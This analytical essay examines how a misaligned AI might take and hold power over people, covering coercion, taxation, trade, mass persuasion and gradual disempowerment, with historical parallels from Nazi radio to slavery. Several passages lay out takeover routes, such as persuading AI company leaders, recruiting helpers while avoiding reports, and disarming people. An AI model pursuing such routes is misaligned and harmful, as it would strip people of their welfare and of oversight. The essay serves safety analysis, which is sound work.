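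The AI never trades in the second or third case. Thompson assumes that taking always brings in more than buying, even after people have fled or cut production. People give up part of what they make because the AI could take all of it, which is restrained coercion. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI would feed, educate and provide healthcare for its slaves if this increased what it could extract from them. The model therefore supports restrained coercion as much as payment. It gives the AI a reason to keep people alive and productive, but the AI could still keep them poor and unfree.

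### Payment in advance

An AI again has reason to pay in Thompson's last case, where it gets one chance to take from people and has no stake in what they produce afterwards. The idea comes from economist Peter Leeson's 2007 study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, so that there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first and wait for them to make the goods.

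Suppose the AI could gain 50 from the goods after paying for them, or 30 by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay in advance if it values a gain at delivery at least 60% as much as the same gain now. People don't need to organise a strike for this to work, because anyone who built up a large stock would expect to lose it.

Thompson's AI can steal goods, buy them or walk away, but it can't threaten to hurt people unless they produce more. A real AI with that much power could try forced labour, and having no goods to steal would not protect people from that. Whether it would still prefer to pay depends on how hard the work is to specify and monitor. Zinc is easy to weigh, so producing it is a poor example of work that an AI would have to pay for.

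### Whether people would stay worth taxing

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But the third case also requires people's output to remain valuable to the AI. In the example, the AI taxes because it can take only 10 a year after a seizure. If it could instead seize people's land and mines and have robots work them for more than 40 a year, the AI would gain more from seizing than from taxing at any discount factor. Patience would then make matters worse for people, because a patient AI would give more weight to the extra income in later years.

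The argument that human work would still be valuable to an AI relies on comparative advantage, the idea that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she pays Betty, an accountant, $300 to do it, even though Betty takes an hour. Similarly, an AI that wanted to spend all its computing power on finding prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers.

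But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. If Alice could do her taxes in one minute, she would pay Betty no more than about $17. A very fast AI would pay little for routine work unless the value of its time had risen as much as its speed. Salib and Goldstein expect that value to rise a great deal. They think people could become immensely wealthy from this trade, but they aren't certain of it.

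Whether an AI would hire people also depends on what it is short of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI that is short of chips can save them by hiring people. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do the work itself, seize the power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a powerful AI might end such a shortage by building fusion reactors. It might equally end a shortage of chips by building chip factories, and then it would want more energy and land to run them. People need land too, and farming alone takes up about 44% of the world's habitable land.

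Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that legal rights wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat people with almost no losses and needed nothing from them. They think this would take extraordinary power, including weapons that worked before people could destroy the resources the AI wanted. With a less powerful AI, either the likely losses from a war or the gains from trade could be enough to keep the peace. Thompson suggests that people might bribe a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it did to them, but they would first have to find something it wanted.

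Patience is also a doubtful assumption, because an AI that cares about the distant future may still be in a hurry. Suppose an AI cares equally about every year but can double its capital annually. It then values one unit of resources now as much as two next year, so its discount factor is 0.5 and it seizes everything. In the example, any return above 50% a year has this effect unless people's taxable output is also growing quickly. A yearly chance of more than one in three that a rival will overthrow the AI has the same effect. Thompson's argument from long life therefore works best for an AI that is secure and growing slowly. It is weaker for an AI in the contest stage if that AI faces strong rivals and can expand quickly.

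### What a settlement would leave people

Even if an AI preferred a settlement to a war, the settlement could leave people far worse off than they are now. An AI that was nearly certain to win a war, with little loss to itself, could offer them very little. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a formal model to show that a peaceful and efficient agreement can leave people poorer than they were before AI.

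One reply is that a small share of a much larger economy could still make people rich. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times the world's output today. But people would have to survive until then, and in the early years they would need much of the land and energy that a fast-growing AI wanted for itself.

Another reply is that the terms might be terrible but still worth accepting. *Agenda*, a plan for trading with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that would almost certainly win a fight but would rather not risk it. The AI offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe and keeps the rest. Accepting is much better for people than fighting and probably losing everything, although *Agenda* concedes that they would already have failed catastrophically at alignment. The example is a good reason to be able to negotiate with such an AI, though not much of a reason to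 build one.

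## The case that an AI would rule by persuasion

People who negotiate with an AI know that its goals differ from theirs. If the AI could persuade them to share its goals, or to believe that they already did, there would be nothing to negotiate.

Bostrom listed social manipulation among the cognitive superpowers an AI might have. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that part of his book, an AI could use it to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it preferred. Bostrom counted the skill as a superpower only if the AI's ability substantially exceeded that of the rest of civilisation combined.

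The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could take control with persuasive skill only slightly beyond a human's, since a superintelligence could do whatever Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon did. The AI would help several ambitious people seek power, then concentrate on those who made progress. If one became a dictator, he could order the public to build whatever the AI needed. The essay predicts that the first targets would be the leaders of AI companies, because they want to believe their own systems are benevolent and those systems write code that runs almost everywhere. As evidence that existing systems can manipulate some adults, it cites people who have ruined their lives under the influence of chatbots.

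Persuasion would suit an AI in the early stage of seeking control because it needs no weapons and looks like ordinary conversation. One system can hold millions of conversations at once. People who sincerely support the AI will also do much of its enforcement by arguing with doubters and reporting saboteurs, so it might not need to monitor people closely.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes a slower route that doesn't require an AI with plans of its own. Companies, governments and political movements would use AI to study audiences, choose what news people see, chat with them and coach human speakers. These tools could learn which messages work faster than past propagandists did, because they could learn constantly from whole populations. Small improvements could add up. If an idea spread 10% further in each round of sharing, it would reach about 2.6 times as many people in the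 tenth round. Kokotajlo thinks this would probably lead to fewer and more powerful ideologies. But he calls the essay speculation, and he expects the tools to improve gradually while defences improve too.

One objection is that power works like an efficient market, where people adapt to each new trick and no persuader keeps an advantage for long. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that political geniuses such as Lenin and Hitler have overcome this resistance during crises, and that an AI could wait for a crisis or cause one. But both men also had armed followers, so their careers can't show what persuasion achieves alone. A commenter on the essay adds that evolution shaped the human mind for persuasion far more than for mathematics, so AI systems may take longer to surpass people at persuasion than at mathematics.

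### How many people a message moves

Researchers compare messages by their persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received a message and didn't already agree with it. Suppose 100 people hear a broadcast in favour of a ruler. Sixty of them would have supported him anyway, and afterwards 70 do. Support has risen by only ten percentage points, but the broadcast has won over 10 of the 40 people it could have won, a persuasion rate of 25%. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, give a formula that also allows for people who never received the message:

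persuasion rate = rise in support / (share reached × share not already in agreement)

If only half the population heard the same broadcast, support would rise by five points, and the formula would still give 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%.

This calculation assumes that the message drives nobody away. If the broadcast won over 12 people but put off two existing supporters, support would rise by only ten, and the formula would give a rate below the true 30% of targets won over. Jun and Lee (2024) show in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* that the calculated rate is then a minimum. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) finds that the rate, as researchers commonly calculate it, doesn't in general measure the causal effect on any particular group. The published figures are best read as rough guides.

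Most of those figures are modest. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey, the Fox News channel has a persuasion rate of about 12% for voting Republican. Door-to-door canvassers in New Haven had a rate of about 16% for getting people to vote, compared with about 1% for mailed cards. In an experiment that compared persuasion with an incentive, a South African lender sent loan offers to 53,000 past clients. Adding a woman's photograph raised applications only from 8.5% to 9.1%, as did cutting the interest rate from 6.5% to 4.5%, though the photograph was much cheaper for the lender.

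### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tested such claims using two sudden changes in what German stations broadcast. Until 1929 the stations carried almost no politics. The government then kept the Nazis off the air and introduced political news that favoured its own side. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. Adena and colleagues compared voting in districts with strong and weak signals. They also checked that signal strength had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, before the government introduced political news.

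Radio helped whichever side controlled it. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, rather than the 18.2% they actually won. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% without radio. Goebbels was exaggerating radio's importance, since his party had already grown from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while radio was being used against it. The 1933 campaign also took place amid arrests and street violence, so that result did not come from persuasion alone.

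The persuasion rate was about 37% for the anti-extremist message of 1930 and 10% for the Nazi message of 1933, assuming each radio subscription reached four voters. Part of the gap may come from the shorter campaign in 1933 and from the Nazis' focus on poor workers, who seldom owned radios. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it, because they can stay at home. In 1999, an independent Russian television channel similarly had a persuasion rate of about 8% for getting people to vote for opposition parties and 65% for getting them not to vote for the government's party. This suggests that an AI would find it easier to persuade people to do nothing than to do something.

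Once the Nazis were secure in power, their propaganda also led some ordinary people to help the regime persecute Jews. Until 1942, deportations of Jews to concentration camps resulted mostly from denunciations by other Germans. In an average city, a radio signal stronger by one standard deviation (a measure of how much signal strength varied between cities) raised deportations by 21% and antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper by 22%. The effects were about three times larger in cities where mobs had attacked Jews during the Black Death, some six centuries earlier. In cities that had Jewish communities at that time but no such attacks, a stronger signal instead reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

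Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who recognised the propaganda as false thought worse of the regime and may have become more willing to hide Jews. But Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that persuasive information moves everyone's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. The two findings may be compatible, because listeners who see through a lie learn something about the liar. An AI's false claims could likewise damage its reputation among people who know the subject.

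In Rwanda in 1994, the radio station RTLM called on the Hutu majority to exterminate the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributes the participation of about 51,000 people in the genocide, roughly 10% of those prosecuted, to the broadcasts. The effect seems to have been stronger where fewer people were educated. A second station that didn't call for genocide had no such effect.

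Much of RTLM's influence reached people who weren't listening. The broadcasts added about 6,000 militia members in villages with reception and another 16,000 as their influence spread between neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. An AI might likewise need to persuade only a few organisers.

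*Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, written for the American free-speech group FIRE, questions how much the station contributed. It points out that Rwandans often gathered to listen where reception was good, so a map of the signal doesn't reliably show who heard it. When its author removed radio reception from the statistical model, the model predicted violence almost as well. This weakens the result but doesn't refute it, because a cause of one tenth of the violence might add little to a forecast of where violence occurred.

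Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) reports political scientist Scott Straus's objection that such broadcasts matter only in a wider context of violence. RTLM also told listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property. Some listeners may have responded to official backing and the prospect of loot without changing their opinion of Tutsis.

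### Dictators who prefer to be popular

A single radio station may be a poor model for an AI that could run a whole country's media. Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many recent dictators rule mainly by managing information. Their examples include Vladimir Putin in his earlier years, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. These leaders persuade citizens that they are competent and then hold elections they expect to win.

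Guriev and Treisman used more than 950 sources to estimate political killings and imprisonment under leaders of non-democracies who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years.

| Share of dictators with | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
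| More than 100 political prisoners in their worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Excluding countries with civil wars makes the fall in killings even steeper. Human rights groups have also become better at finding abuses, so the true decline may be larger than the one in the table.

In Guriev and Treisman's model, a leader is either competent or incompetent. An informed elite can tell which, but the public can't. The public judges the leader by its living standards, state propaganda and what the elite tells it, and it revolts if it decides the leader is incompetent. An incompetent leader can spend money on propaganda, censorship or bribes for the elite, but this leaves less for living standards.

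An example shows why the censorship must be secret. Suppose people think a new leader has a 50% chance of being competent, and that free journalists would expose an incompetent one 80% of the time. If no exposé appears, people should raise their estimate to 83%. A leader who secretly bribes the journalists gets the same benefit. Once people learn of the bribes, the lack of an exposé is no longer evidence of competence, and their estimate falls back to 50% or lower.

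The model predicts that this kind of rule works best in countries at a middle level of development. In poorer countries repression is often cheaper, and in the most modern ones the elite is too large to silence. The model also predicts that educated people will be harder to fool, and Guriev and Treisman found some support for this in Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017. Where governments controlled the press most tightly, graduates were almost eight percentage points less likely than others to say the media were free. In authoritarian states, graduates also approved of their leaders less, although they were more satisfied with their own lives.

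The main objection is that these leaders keep repression in reserve. *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), Guriev and Treisman's formal version of the model, includes a ruler who can also pay for police to put down uprisings. Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people after the 2016 coup attempt. Treisman acknowledged in the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that Putin had become somewhat more violent. Lee once used both pressure and persuasion to break up a student sit-in, cutting off the water and electricity and telling parents that dysentery would spread.

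Low death tolls could also mean that threats are working. But a ruler who depended on fear would want people to know about his violence, and these leaders try to hide theirs. In the speeches that Guriev and Treisman analysed, words about violence made up 0.5% of what such leaders said, compared with 1.4% for openly brutal dictators. Most experts also agree that Putin and Chávez were genuinely popular for long periods. There is good evidence that persuasion can replace much of a ruler's everyday violence, but much weaker evidence that a ruler could do without the police.

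### Which limits an AI might overcome

Rival sources of information are an obstacle mainly before an AI has won. In the contest stage, its opponents would have their own media and probably their own AI systems, and Kokotajlo accepts that the balance of power might not change if every side had equally good tools. An AI in the holding stage could control every channel, and it might come close before then if most people already relied on it for news and advice.

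Discovery is a more serious problem in the early stage. Suppose an AI asks 1,000 people for illicit help and persuades 1% of them. It gains ten helpers, who might be enough to steal a copy of it. But if each of the other 990 has a 1% chance of reporting the request, it should also expect about ten reports. A cleverer AI would be better at choosing targets and at asking for things that sound innocent. It could also avoid outright lies by selecting which true facts people see. Kokotajlo already considers selective reporting a bigger problem than fake news.

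Some facts are hard to hide. Guriev and Treisman note that workers who have lost their jobs don't need a newspaper to know there is a recession. Their earlier model, in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, implies that an incompetent ruler can survive only if economic shocks are not too large. An AI that made people richer would avoid this problem, but it would be ruling partly by incentives.

The hardest limit to overcome may be that people can change their minds without being willing to make sacrifices. Most persuasion studies measure acts that demand little, such as voting, buying or giving a small donation. The effects can also fade. Kalla and Broockman found that voters often forget early campaign messages by election day. An AI that talked to people daily could keep reminding them, and its conversations could be more like a canvasser's visit than a mailed card. Researchers have begun to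 test how persuasive current AI systems are in conversation. Even so, it may be easier to persuade people not to resist than to persuade them to work hard for a cause, because they would have to stay convinced every day to keep working.

Persuasion therefore looks better suited to preventing resistance than to getting people to do years of skilled work. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a persuasive AI would do with its power if it still couldn't run civilisation without people. Another replied that the AI would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once the robots could do the work.

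## The case that an AI would stop needing people's compliance

An AI seeking control would have to choose between threats, payment and persuasion only while it needed something from people. If machines could mine ore, make chips and guard power stations, the AI would no longer need people's work. It could ignore them, outbid them for land and energy, or remove them.

Even an AI that could do without people's work would not be safe from them. Someone who contributes nothing can still cut a cable or help build a rival AI. An AI therefore stops needing compliance altogether only when it needs no human labour and resistance would hinder it very little. Until then people have some leverage, because they can withhold their work or do damage. Mohseni has modelled how much that leverage is worth.

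### How long trade could protect people

Most work on bargaining between people and AI compares a deal with war, but Mohseni compares it with the world before AI, which is a harder standard for a deal to meet. In the basic version of Mohseni's model, people and an AI that doesn't care about them divide a fixed stock of resources, say, 100 units.

AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so people can live as well as before on fewer of them. If each unit becomes five times as productive, people who once used all 100 units need only 20. The AI will give up that much only if their help is worth more than 20 units to it. Suppose its independence is 0.7, meaning it could produce 100 units with people's help and 70 without. It would then give people up to 30 units to keep their help, and any amount between 20 and 30 leaves both sides better off. If its independence is 0.9, it will give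 up at most 10, and no trade can leave people as well off as before.

In general, trade can keep people above their old standard of living only while

independence < 1 − share of resources that people need

In the example, independence has to be below 0.8. The AI must also leave people enough to stay productive, since workers need food, schools and roads. If keeping them productive takes more than matching their old standard, the formula uses the larger share. If upkeep took 25 units, the limit would fall to 0.75.

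| Independence | AI's output without people | Most it would give up for their help | Can trade alone provide the 20 that people need? | Damage people must be able to threaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | Yes | None |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | Yes | None |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | No | More than 10 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 | No | More than 20 |

The AI's overall capability doesn't appear in the formula. An AI that becomes a thousand times more productive gains a thousand times as much as before, with or without people's help, so it will still give up the same share. That share shrinks only as machines learn to do people's jobs.

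The last column of the table shows coercion in the other direction, where people threaten the AI. At an independence of 0.9, people who could destroy 15 units of output could demand as much as 25. But the strength of their threat depends on the share of the AI's total possible output that they can destroy. If the AI's output grows tenfold and people can still destroy only the same few power stations, the threatened damage falls from 15% of output to 1.5%. An AI that gives way only to threats would also be better off without people, so it has a reason to disarm them.

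### Why people could lose out sooner

The formula gives the point at which a good deal becomes impossible, but people may get a bad deal long before then. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For people, this could be much less than they had before AI, because a powerful AI might seize or buy up their land and energy.

Suppose the AI's independence is only 0.3, so it could give people up to 70 of every 100 units produced and be no worse off than without them. If 5 units would keep people working, and refusing would leave them with even less, an AI that bargains hard enough will give them only 5. Even if productivity has risen fivefold, those 5 units are only a quarter of the 20 that people used to produce.

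Patience, speed and an ability to make binding commitments could all make an AI a hard bargainer. Mohseni traces a possible path where an AI's bargaining power grows along with its independence. People on this path need a third of the resources to keep their old standard. Trade could in principle protect them until the AI's independence reached 0.67, but they fall below that standard at about 0.34. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that left both sides better off than before was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and don't estimate real odds.

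People also lose leverage when they compete with one another. Suppose an AI needs copper, and either of two countries could supply all of it. If one asks for 20 units in return, the other can win the contract by asking for 19, and the bidding continues until the winner is barely better off than with no contract. An AI may therefore need humanity as a whole without needing any particular country. A group keeps its leverage only if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, or if suppliers hold together as a cartel.

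In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls such an input and does well until independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a good deal by the time independence reaches 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. Competition between AIs for human partners would help people, but no AI would offer people more than their help was worth.

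### Whether people need leverage to be safe

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni answers that comparative advantage ensures only that people's work adds some value, which might still be less than they need to live on.

If $2 of computing can replace a mechanic's day of work, for example, an AI will pay no more than $2 for that work, even if a day's food costs $5. Smith, like Salib and Goldstein, makes an exception for an AI that could turn people's energy supply into more computing. But people might keep finding new tasks that machines can't do. Independence would then stay well below 1, and trade could protect people indefinitely.

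An AI whose goals can be satisfied would also be less dangerous. Mohseni scores an AI's concern for people from 0, where it values only its own goal, to 1, where it values only their welfare. When the AI was most independent and in the strongest position, it typically needed a score of 0.98 to leave people as well off as before if its demand for resources grew with its abilities, and 0.51 if its demand didn't grow. The units are arbitrary, but the gap shows that the danger depends heavily on whether the AI ever has enough resources.

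Barnett compares people who no longer matter to an AI with hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in the way of modern people's plans and so give them little reason to fight. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. Barnett accepts that people unintentionally harm wild animals by clearing forests, but thinks AIs would treat people better because people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up.

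A commenter replied to Barnett that the terms of any deal would keep getting worse for people, until the AIs offered them a painless death in return for not resisting. Technically, both sides would still prefer that to a war. Barnett doubts that such extortion would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. He expects people to get at least a comfortable retirement.

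Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere. But new wealth doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to share, and the AI can make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for an AI with limited wants, or one that can expand in places people don't use.

### Handing over power without a seizure

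Institutions might also give power to AI for ordinary reasons, without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to run. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies have had to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments have needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to look after people weakens, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

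Each step could look sensible at the time. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government automates its army because its rival has. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified projection in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. They also doubt that one institution can make up for the failure of another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but the government they depend on no longer needs them.

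People who own capital could grow rich during this process and still lose control. Suppose AIs start with 1% of the world's capital and double it every year, while people's capital grows by 50% a year. After 16 years the AIs own half. People have more than 600 times their original capital, but there is no more land than before, and the AIs can now bid as much for it as people can. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such competition could eventually make even necessities unaffordable.

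Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025), which compares income from AI to income from oil. Governments and companies that rely on AI income would have little financial reason to educate or employ anyone. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for government budgets to become more like those of Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%.

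A misaligned AI taking this route would have to do very little. It could be useful and wait for people to become dependent on it, without ever making a threat.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts describe the feedback that would speed up the loss of control but leave out the feedback that could slow it, such as political movements against AI. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to replace them may revolt before it can. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth, but resistance has to come while the economy still depends on workers.

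### Land, oil and horses

Hunter-gatherers pose no threat to modern people partly because farmers and colonists took most of their land long ago. How colonists treated the people they found depended heavily on whether they wanted workers or land. In Peru, the Spaniards wanted silver and forced villagers to mine it, while settlers in the American south-east wanted land and drove out the people living there.

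During the eighteenth century, Britain, France and Spain competed for the Cherokee and their neighbours as military allies and suppliers of deerskins. After 1815 the United States had no serious rival in the region, the deerskin trade had declined, and cotton was making the land valuable. The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. The army rounded them up anyway in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died in camps or on the journey west. Across the region, planters brought in enslaved people to grow cotton on land that Native nations had lost. The planters coerced the people whose labour they wanted, but backed the removal of Native nations because they wanted their land.

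The Cherokee had lost both kinds of leverage in Mohseni's model because the United States no longer needed their trade or feared their alliances. The comparison fits an AI that wants land or energy and has robots to exploit them. It fits less well if the AI can grow faster elsewhere, but living on unwanted land protected other Native nations only temporarily. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota, but an army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877.

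Oil states show that rulers who don't need their people's taxes can treat them well or badly. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each country had a single autocrat throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

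Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. Two countries are too few to prove this, but the pattern matches Mohseni's second kind of leverage, since Omanis could threaten the sultan's rule if he neglected them. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

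The comparison with oil probably understates the danger from AI. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine add that AI surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless, so a ruler who had bought people off could go back to repression. The comparison may overstate the danger in one respect, because competition between AI companies could lower prices and spread the gains more widely than oil revenue is spread.

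Mohseni compares people with working animals. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries replaced them. Their numbers had grown during the railway age because goods still had to be carried to and from stations. One technology can therefore raise demand for a worker for decades before a later one ends it.

But horses never owned anything or voted, and their owners decided how many to breed. People start out owning the machines and running the governments, so they have far more ways to protect themselves. The horse population has since recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding. In Mohseni's terms, horses lost their leverage and survived on their owners' care.

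### How much AI still depends on people

Current AI systems still have roughly zero independence, in Mohseni's terms. Cotra uses "adequacy" to mean the first point at which machines could produce anything at all in an industry without people. In 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that no major sector had reached it, because output would fall to zero if everyone working in the sector were removed. AI research seemed very close to adequacy, but making and powering the chips did not.

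Chip production shows how many people an AI might still depend on. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, production can grow only as fast as its slowest step, and most chip designers rely on the know-how of one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay no attention to those engineers behind the curtain* (2025) traces TSMC's supplies to Japanese diamond saws, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and Dutch machines that print the circuits. Tens of thousands of scientists and engineers take part in production.

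Robots haven't removed this dependence. SBS Swiss Business School's *Hidden labor behind humanoid robots* (2026) points out that many humanoid models still need a lot of human labour for training and operation. People also label the data that AI systems learn from. The Loop's *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines* cites an estimate that about 70,000 people did this work in India in 2021. But dependence on a group doesn't always give its members leverage. TSMC would be very hard to replace, whereas many of the data workers are on short-term contracts and compete with one another.

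Forecasters disagree about how long AI will depend on people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate when AI systems could keep running and multiplying if everyone died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

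Cotra and Lee differ partly over robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly lack good enough minds, which AI progress could supply. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too, because they handle objects clumsily and break down too often. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he says, restarting the factories might take decades. Cotra replies that companies have a strong profit motive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a clever enough AI could relearn it by trial and error. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), she wrote in March 2026 that she had underestimated AI capabilities and that predictions she had made in January were already starting to come true.

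Well before robots can do everything, an AI might need human bodies but little human expertise. Cotra imagines unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests that a few thousand of these workers might be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee guesses it would take tens of millions of workers.

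Such workers would be easy to replace, so they would have little bargaining power, and the cameras would show whether they were following instructions. Threats work best for simple tasks that are easy to check. An AI might therefore find forced labour most practical when it almost no longer needed people.

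## What it costs to watch and guard people who are forced to work

A worker who wears a camera and an earpiece is cheap to watch. For most of history, anyone who used forced labour had to find people to watch the workers. Forced workers needed a lot of watching because, unlike employees who earn more when they produce more, people who work only to avoid punishment gain almost nothing by working well, and can gain a great deal by resting, breaking a tool or running away.

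### What slave owners had to police

Barzel (1977), in *An Economic Analysis of Slavery*, imagines an owner who can see everything at no cost. Such an owner would push slaves to the limit of their strength, give them only the food and shelter that the work required, and keep everything else they produced. Real owners had to spend money to find out what each person could do and to make them do it. They stopped adding supervision when it cost more than it brought in, which left slaves with some idle time. Sometimes paying slaves cost less than hiring another overseer.

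Much of Barzel's evidence comes from Frederick Law Olmsted, a journalist who toured the American South in the 1850s. Olmsted described an overseer who rode up and down a line of workers, and whenever he reached one end, the people at the other end stopped working until he turned round. Owners also complained constantly of sabotage, which workers had a reason to commit because they could rest while a tool was broken. Barzel admits that a researcher who gathers examples in this way may overlook the ones that don't fit, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

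Owners could save on supervision by checking results instead of effort. Some gave each worker a fixed patch of ground to clear and inspected it at the end of the day. This worked only when the patches were equally difficult. On one rice plantation, rain had made some places much harder to burn clear than others, so the owner had the women work by the day under a driver, who was a slave acting as foreman. They burned the ground well enough but covered at most a quarter of the usual area. The owner blamed laziness, but the rain must explain some of the shortfall.

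Matching each quota to the worker's strength would also have given everyone a reason to seem weak, so owners often set the same quota for everyone in a broad class, such as "half hands" or "full hands". Strong workers could finish by two in the afternoon, while weak ones might work themselves to exhaustion. Barzel argues that even an owner who cared only about money might accept an occasional death from overwork, because lowering the quota for one person would encourage the others to feign weakness.

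Owners also policed what people consumed. They handed out food instead of cash, and some did so on Wednesdays so that workers couldn't sell it for whiskey on Sundays. One manager offered the local liquor sellers far more than their land was worth if they moved away.

Some skilled slaves bought their own freedom within ten years. If owners had been able to extract everything a slave could produce, paying the price would have taken a whole working life. Olmsted tells of a man whose labour should have brought in $150 a year but brought in $18, while his medical care cost $45. The executor in charge of him then offered him his freedom for about $400, and the man soon raised the money, mostly by working overtime in a tobacco factory. But such offers could also encourage bad work, because a slave who seemed worthless could buy freedom more cheaply. Some owners therefore had a reason to announce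 that they would never sell.

### Work that needs effort and work that needs care

Threats suit some jobs better than others. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) separates work that mainly needs effort, such as hauling ore, from work that mainly needs care, such as tending vines. A supervisor can easily see when someone stops hauling, and fear may make people haul faster. Fear is much less useful when the job needs attention and judgement. Fenoaltea cites psychological research suggesting that anger improves physical but not mental performance, and an estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack fire their rifles. Historians have since disputed similar estimates from the Second World War, so the rifle estimate is weak support for the theory.

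Careless or resentful workers can also do expensive damage. In the American South, the buildings, animals, tools and other property that a slave could harm were worth about $200 per slave, roughly a quarter of an average slave's price. A Roman slave who tended vines could be looking after planted land that had cost the owner about five times the slave's price. Whipping him might make him prune faster, but a few bad cuts to the vines could ruin years of growth.

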